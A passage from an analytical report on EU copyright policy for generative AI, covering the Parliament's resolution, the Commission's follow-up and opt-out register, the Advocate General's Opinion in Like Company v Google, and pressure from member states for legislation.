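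Paragraph 16 combines the two ideas. EU legislators could make respect for opt-outs a condition of selling models in the EU without declaring that copying in Japan infringed European copyright. That would fit better with the territorial limits of copyright, but it would give rights holders less because, as Quintais points out, a breach of the AI Act leads to administrative penalties, not a copyright claim. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but rights holders receive none of the fine.

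Some scholars have suggested a middle course, in which the copyright duty applies if a developer scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais doubts that this would work, because many websites store copies on servers around the world to load faster. A court would struggle to establish which country a crawler had fetched a page from.

How the ban would fare under trade law is harder to judge. CCIA Europe bases its objection on the Berne Convention and on comity, the respect that states owe each other's laws, rather than on World Trade Organization rules. Those rules mainly concern whether a country treats foreign suppliers worse than its own. A ban that applied equally to European and foreign developers would have a fair chance of passing that test. It would be more vulnerable to the objection that it penalises conduct that was lawful where it took place. Parliament inserted "in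 accordance with EU and international law" in paragraph 16 but did not explain how the ban would meet that condition.

Parliament also does not say how serious a violation must be, and any workable law would need a threshold. A developer usually cannot remove one photograph from a trained model, so a strict reading would ban a model trained on billions of items because of a single unlawful copy.

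Keller wrote in May 2026 that the AI Act's existing attempt to reach foreign developers had done little in practice to change their behaviour. This was an early assessment, because the Commission's AI Office was not due to gain its enforcement powers until August.

### Special treatment for news media

In paragraphs 5 to 8, Parliament wants rights holders, "especially from the press and news media sector", to have "full control" over the use of their content. For training, they would still have to opt out, supported by disclosure requirements. Paragraph 6 requires their express consent for uses beyond training, such as retrieval-augmented generation.

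With this change, a chatbot would need permission from the regional newspaper with the free news site before fetching this morning's article to answer a reader's question, even if the newspaper had never opted out of training.

Since 2019, press publishers have had an EU right over the online use of their publications by digital services, separate from the copyright in each article. Parliament suggests that the Commission explore extending this and similar rights, including for broadcasters, to cover AI uses. A collecting society could then license the content for publishers, unless a publisher preferred to negotiate alone.

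COMMUNIA sees this as a new exclusive right that would give news stronger protection than other copyrighted works and could exclude it from the text and data mining exceptions altogether. After the committee vote, COMMUNIA reported that at least some members had not intended to create such a right, but it still thought the wording went too far.

Parliament requires consent only for purposes "beyond training", so COMMUNIA overstates the requirement when it writes that training would need explicit consent. But those purposes include uses "conducive to the production of AI-generated, competing offerings" in the rights holder's main markets. A publisher's lawyer could argue that training a news chatbot is such a use, so COMMUNIA has reason to worry about a broad reading.

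There are good reasons to treat retrieval separately. Keller notes that a retrieved article can be traced to a particular answer, that publishers can control access to it, and that most known licensing deals involve such uses. But these reasons apply equally to news, recipes and travel guides, so they do not justify a special right for the press. In the Like Company case, the EU's Court of Justice is considering part of the question of whether retrieval needs permission under existing law.

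Parliament also asks the Commission to assess, and propose where appropriate, compensation from AI companies that "demonstrably divert traffic and revenue" from news outlets. It mentions local and regional media in particular. Suppose a newspaper's monthly visits fall from 100,000 to 70,000 after a search engine introduces AI summaries. The newspaper would have to separate the effect of the summaries from that of, say, a new paywall or a quiet month, and the search company holds much of the relevant data. Because payment would depend on lost readers rather than on copying, it would be closer to a competition remedy than to a copyright licence.

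Naming the source does not solve this problem. Kochetkov cites research that found no attribution in more than 30% of answers from leading AI search tools and warned that a creator can be credited "and still lose the traffic". Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) reports that the industry fears separate protection for news will lead to different compliance rules for each creative sector.

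Parliament has another aim that conflicts with full control. In recital AC, MEPs say that AI systems must take account of "the full spectrum of press publications" and not favour some over others. If several conservative newspapers refuse a licence and their liberal competitors accept, a chatbot cannot draw on the whole spectrum without using the newspapers that refused.

In paragraph 8, Parliament asks the Commission to enforce existing law, using the Digital Services Act to address risks to media pluralism on very large platforms and search engines, and the Digital Markets Act to act against dominant platforms that favour their own AI services.

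### Who owns what an AI system produces?

Voss's draft stated that "AI-generated content should remain ineligible for copyright protection". In paragraph 25, Parliament limits the exclusion to content "fully generated by AI that does not meet the established criteria", and asks for that content's public domain status to be clearly determined. Anyone may use a work in the public domain without permission.

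The criteria come from the Court of Justice. A work must be original, meaning it is the author's own intellectual creation, and it must be identifiable with sufficient precision and objectivity. Paragraph 25 therefore largely restates existing law, whereas the draft could have been read as denying protection to anything made with the help of AI.

Works made partly with AI are harder to judge, and Parliament sets no threshold for protecting them. Suppose an illustrator writes 200 prompts, chooses one image and repaints the figures. The repainted parts may well qualify for protection, but it is less clear whether the prompts and the choice of image do. Recital AD does not help, because it divides outputs into "AI-generated" and "human-created" according to whether they meet the criteria for protection, and many works are a mixture.

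It is also hard to tell when something is in the public domain. A company can put its name on a wholly AI-generated picture and demand a licence fee, and a customer who suspects this has little means of proving that AI made it.

### Infringing copies, parodies and deepfakes

An AI output that isn't protected by copyright can still infringe someone else's copyright, for example if a chatbot reproduces a song's lyrics or an image generator reproduces a protected character. Voss's draft asked the Commission to explore measures against such infringements. Parliament kept the request in paragraph 26 but added that the measures must not prevent lawful outputs, including private use, quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody, pastiche and incidental inclusion.

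This addition matters because the obvious measure is an automatic filter. A filter can detect four lines of a song in an output, but the output may be an illegal copy, a review or a parody. Some AI providers already filter outputs, and Quintais warns that this may have a chilling effect on freedom of expression. COMMUNIA welcomed the safeguards and thought they might point to improvements on current law. Parliament does not say who should decide whether a blocked output was a parody, or how a user could complain.

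The resolution also covers deepfakes, which were not in the operative part of Voss's draft. In paragraph 27, Parliament asks the Commission to investigate protection against the spread of AI-generated imitations of people without their consent. It adds that digital service providers must have a clear obligation to act against the illegal use of a person's body, face or voice.

Copyright is a poor tool for this. It protects a song, and a related right protects a singer's recorded performance, but neither protects the sound of the singer's voice. CCIA Europe therefore prefers personality rights, with broad exceptions for parody, news reporting and art. It would hold liable the people who create and share harmful imitations, rather than the companies that provide the AI system. That may be fair to developers, but an actor whose imitator is anonymous would have nobody to sue and would still need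 the platform to remove the video.

In paragraph 28, Parliament calls for clear labels on "purely AI-generated content" and for an EU code of practice on labelling. The AI Act already requires providers to mark AI outputs in a machine-readable form, but Parliament is more concerned with what audiences see on music, video and other creative platforms. Under this wording, a song with AI-generated music and a human singer would need no label, because it would not be "purely" AI-generated.

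## What has the Commission done in response?

The Commission has not proposed a law. In its written follow-up to the resolution, it points to work already under way, promises to study or "explore" most of the other demands, and leaves some of the most contentious ones unanswered. It has since consulted rights holders and AI companies on what it calls a "potential initiative".

The follow-up was filed on 27 July 2026. The Commission evidently wrote it earlier, because it lists a code of practice on labelling AI content as still expected in early June.

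### The written follow-up

The European Commission lists the paragraphs of the resolution it is answering above each part of its reply, 16 of the 29 in total. The table groups the main demands by the Commission's answer.

| Parliament's demand | The Commission's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable formats for opt-outs | It is helping rights holders and AI companies agree on a list of formats | Under way |
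| A register of opt-outs | It is finishing a feasibility study | Under way |
| Labels on AI-generated content | It relies on the AI Act and a voluntary code | Under way |
| Clearer copyright rules for generative AI | It is reviewing the Copyright Directive and will explore the need for changes | To be explored |
| A licensing market with fair payment | It will explore measures that make licences easier to conclude | To be explored |
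| Disclosure of the works used | It relies on the AI Act's public summary and will explore "complementary mechanisms" | To be explored |
| More control for news publishers | It will examine how well their 2019 right has worked | To be explored |
| Measures against infringing outputs | It will commission a study of detection and removal technology | To be explored |
| Protection against deepfakes | It will examine whether copyright, personality rights or AI law fits best | To be explored |
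| A presumption that a work was used | None | Unanswered |
| Payment for past use | None | Unanswered |
| A ban on models trained abroad in breach of EU copyright rules | None | Unanswered |
| Public domain status of AI outputs | None | Unanswered |

The Commission cites paragraph 24, which contains the presumption of use, above its reply on transparency, and paragraph 21, which raises payment for past uses, above its reply on licensing. But it does not discuss either demand. It never cites paragraph 16, which covers models trained abroad.

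This is not a refusal, since the Commission also promises to investigate how to strengthen rights holders' position in enforcing their rights against AI companies, and a presumption of use would be an obvious candidate. The ban on models is harder to fit into anything the Commission has promised.

On licensing, the Commission wants different kinds of rights holders to be paid in a way that respects the "market value" of their work, and AI companies to have legitimate access to high-quality content. It acknowledges both individual and collective licences. The reference to market value fits Parliament's preference for negotiated prices better than it fits Voss's fixed share of turnover, but the Commission mentions neither a fee nor a levy.

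The Commission's main commitment on the law itself is to review the Copyright Directive. It will examine what effect the text and data mining exceptions have had and whether they are still relevant. The directive sets no deadline for this review.

### A register that recognises the work

The most concrete item in the follow-up is the study of an opt-out register with digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file's content, such as the pattern of light and dark in a picture. A resized copy without metadata has nearly the same fingerprint as the original.

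A photographer whose picture appears on 50 news sites would submit it to the register once. An AI developer would calculate fingerprints for the pictures in its dataset, compare them with those in the register, and remove the matches. This would work whichever site a picture came from, even if someone had deleted the photographer's name. Fingerprint matching therefore answers the objection that a list of names and titles would achieve little.

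Fingerprinting works less well for text, because a fingerprint that recognises a copied article may miss a paraphrase or a short extract. Fingerprints may also miss heavily cropped pictures. False matches would matter less, since a developer with billions of pictures loses little if it removes a few thousand by mistake.

The Commission presents the register as a "complementary" tool because the Berne Convention bars countries from making copyright protection depend on a formality such as registration. If only registered works were safe from AI training, authors could argue that the EU had introduced such a formality. An opt-out in a website's robots.txt file would therefore have to remain valid even if the work was not registered.

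Work on opt-out formats began before Parliament voted. The Commission, with support from EUIPO, consulted on them from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, and extended the original deadline by two weeks (Kochetkov, 2025, *Who Owns the Knowledge?*). It wanted machine-readable protocols that developers can implement with current technology.

The result will matter most to companies that have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, because they have committed to following suitable protocols from this process as well as robots.txt. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises AI developers, also checks whether companies that have not signed respect opt-outs.

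### Existing disclosure rules

The Commission responds to Parliament's request for an itemised list of works by referring to its existing template for public summaries. Under the template, small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% of the domains they scraped or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A start-up that scraped 100,000 domains would have to list only 1,000, while a large company would have to list 10,000.

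The timetable also delays information about older models. According to Kochetkov, developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. These include the models that the dispute was first about.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. The European Commission says the office will check whether summaries follow the template. Courts still decide whether a developer infringed copyright.

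The Commission also recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, which of their works on a particular internet domain they used. This would be more useful than the summary to the regional newspaper with the free news site, which could ask about its own domain even if that domain is too small to appear on the list. But the recommendation is voluntary, and a company that expects a lawsuit has little reason to follow it.

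### The consultations of 2026

The Commission first held a call for evidence, an open invitation to comment on its review of copyright rules. On 29 September 2026 it opened a more detailed consultation, aimed at rights holders, AI companies, collecting societies, research organisations, consumer groups and national authorities. The Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* lists four subjects: AI, piracy of live events, payment for performers and music producers, and copyright in research.

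Generative AI is the largest topic in the European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, taking up three of the six thematic pages. One page is general, another covers licensing and enforcement, and the third covers AI-generated imitations of performers.

The last of these takes up Parliament's request on deepfakes but narrows it to performers. Parliament wanted to protect everyone from having their body, face or voice imitated without consent. Performers already have rights under EU copyright law, so the Commission could extend those rights without legislating for everyone else.

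Creative Commons, the organisation behind widely used free licences, thinks this is the wrong approach. In *Key Issues* (2026), its list of points for the consultation, it argues that personality rights or similar rules would protect a person's autonomy better than copyright. CCIA Europe agrees on this point.

Creative Commons also asks for a standard for opt-outs and an EU register, a position close to Parliament's. Its position on money is closer to Open Future's. It proposes a levy to finance a general fund for openly available information, which would not give individual rights holders a claim to payment. The fund might benefit an online encyclopaedia, but it would not directly benefit a songwriter who wants royalties.

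The consultation closed on 3 November 2026. That day, an adviser to the EU's highest court published his views on many of the same questions, too late for most respondents to take them into account.

### Like Company v Google

In its follow-up, the Commission leaves it to the Court of Justice to interpret Article 4 and cites Like Company v Google (case C-250/25), the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach that court.

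Like Company is a Hungarian press publisher. It sued Google over the alleged use of its articles to train the Gemini models, and over answers in which the Gemini chatbot allegedly reproduced their content. One of the stories concerned a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court referred four questions, which Quintais summarises in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026):

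1. Does a chatbot make a press publication available to the public when it displays content from it?
2. Does training a language model involve reproduction, the legal term for copying?
3. If so, does the mining exception in Article 4 cover those copies?
4. Does the chatbot's provider reproduce a press publication when the chatbot displays content from it?

On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his Opinion. An advocate general is a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide. The judges often follow these Opinions but do not have to. The Court had not ruled by early December.

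The Commission told Parliament that the Court would settle the question, but it had argued to the Court that the whole reference was inadmissible. Szpunar disagrees that the whole reference is inadmissible. He concedes that the Hungarian court described the technology imprecisely and is "evidently lost in the AI landscape", but thinks the judges have enough information to help it with the issue of the chatbot's answers.

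The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) finds the second and third questions, which concern training, inadmissible because they are hypothetical. The Court answers only questions that a national court needs answered to decide the case before it. Szpunar gives two reasons why these questions are hypothetical. First, nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Second, the press publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, and training is not such a use, so Like Company would have no claim under that right even if it could prove the training.

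#### His views on training

Szpunar discusses training anyway, in case the judges want to address it, and warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He finds that training involves reproduction, so a developer needs permission or an exception.

Szpunar then considers whether Article 4 is that exception, and finds that the three-step test does not require a different interpretation. In his view, the exception concerns a special case, does not conflict with the normal exploitation of works and does not unreasonably harm rights holders. Lucchi had told Parliament that most generative AI training would fail this test. Szpunar's reasoning suggests that Article 4 covers training where the owner has not opted out. COMMUNIA and Keller hold this view, while Voss rejects it.

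The Opinion's discussion of training outside the EU is also hypothetical. A judgment that follows the Opinion would therefore not resolve the Article 4 question or whether EU copyright law applies to training abroad, and Parliament would still lack the swift clarification it requested. Hungarian courts have referred two more cases on generative AI and copyright, Manchester United Fanatics Klub (C-806/26) and Mobilguru (C-829/26). Like Company reached the Court in 2025 and is still pending, so at that pace the two new cases are unlikely to end before 2028.

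#### His test for chatbot answers

Szpunar's main proposal is about retrieval-augmented generation, which he treats as an online use of a press publication. He also finds that the press publishers' right can govern it without breaching territoriality. Such a breach is much harder to avoid when the training took place abroad.

Under his test, a chatbot makes an article available to the public if the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in answers to related questions and users can do without the original entirely. Anyone may still use the facts in the article.

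Suppose the regional newspaper reports that the council will close a swimming pool. A chatbot may tell readers about the closure, the date and the cost. But the newspaper has a claim if the chatbot regularly repeats the article's wording and structure so fully that nobody needs to open the article. One answer that happens to resemble the article would not be enough.

The newspaper could gather evidence for this by asking the chatbot 50 related questions and comparing the answers with its article, which is far easier than proving what is in a training dataset. But a chatbot that states the same facts in new words could take just as many readers without meeting the first condition. Parliament's demand for express consent before any such use of news would go well beyond Szpunar's test.

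Publishers might also have an argument based on the technical copies that the system may make when it retrieves an article. Szpunar thinks that whether the law freely permits these copies depends on the circumstances.

The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had also given an opinion on the case. Quintais, who helped draft the opinion, writes on the Kluwer Copyright Blog that it proposed no comparable test. The society urged the Court to stay within the limits of the press publishers' right and not to draw broad conclusions from uncertain facts. Its caution is understandable, since "systematically recognisable" would be a new standard and the Hungarian court has yet to establish how Gemini used the articles.

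### Governments ask for a proposal

National governments took up the resolution within two months. In a note for the culture ministers' meeting in May 2026, Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovenia, Slovakia and Spain quoted the resolution at length, including the passage on "widespread violation of copyright rules" for which MEPs had cited no evidence. They asked only for a "thorough assessment" of EU copyright law (Council of the European Union, *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework*, 2026).

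The request had grown stronger by 17 November, when Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported that Germany and ten other countries were urging the Commission to propose new legislation. Others joined before the culture ministers met on 20 November, bringing the group to fifteen. *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (Schlinger, 2026) lists Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands and Spain among its members, and *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hesse, 2026) also names Poland.

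The governments want a proposal "as soon as possible" and fair payment for creators whose work AI companies use. Wolfram Weimer, the German culture minister who led the initiative, also called for more transparency about training data and better enforcement. Under the initiative, AI companies should still have lawful access to protected works. These aims largely match Parliament's, but as Hesse points out, the initiative itself creates no duties for AI companies.

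The day before the meeting, Burnod (2026) reported in *IA et droit d'auteur* that rights holders in France had lobbied President Emmanuel Macron and the government to support the initiative. The National Assembly also had a bill by Senator Laure Darcos on its agenda that day. The bill would create a presumption in French law that AI companies have used cultural works. The Commission had given Parliament no answer on the same kind of presumption.

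Fifteen of the 27 governments are a simple majority in the Council, which represents them in EU lawmaking. Under Article 241 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, that is enough to make the same kind of formal request that Parliament can make under Article 225. The fifteen chose a joint declaration instead, much as Parliament chose the weaker of its two options.

They would also have just enough votes to pass a copyright law in the Council if they represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The six countries named above have about 59%, so the full group is probably near the threshold. However, countries that want a proposal may still disagree about what it should say.

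The German government and Parliament may differ on how AI companies should pay. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* reported on 27 November that the German government wants an EU payment scheme for AI-generated texts, music and videos that compete with creators' work. Payment would then depend on whether the output competes with that work, while Parliament wants rights holders to negotiate licences for the use of their works.

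On 3 December, thirteen countries led by Germany called for a revision of EU copyright rules that would oblige AI companies to pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). That is two fewer countries than had requested a proposal, but it does not necessarily mean that two governments changed their minds, since a demand for compulsory payment is more specific.

### The Culture Committee's vote

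On 1 December 2026, Parliament's Committee on Culture and Education adopted recommendations for an EU strategy on AI in the cultural and creative sectors, with 21 votes in favour and 3 abstentions. The Commission plans to publish the strategy in the first quarter of 2027, Bion reported in May in *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration*.

The committee wants the strategy to ensure a transparent licensing market. It also asks the Commission to assess how AI affects market concentration and the bargaining power of authors and independent companies, according to *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* (Schlinger, 2026). Publicly funded AI projects that use protected works would have to comply fully with copyright and transparency rules. The EU could enforce this requirement through its grant conditions, without changing copyright law.

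The rapporteur, the Portuguese EPP member Hélder Sousa Silva, defended creators' right to refuse the use of their works for AI training, but he was more cautious about legislation than the fifteen governments. He wants the EU to first enforce existing rules and identify clear gaps, then call for targeted proposals only where appropriate.
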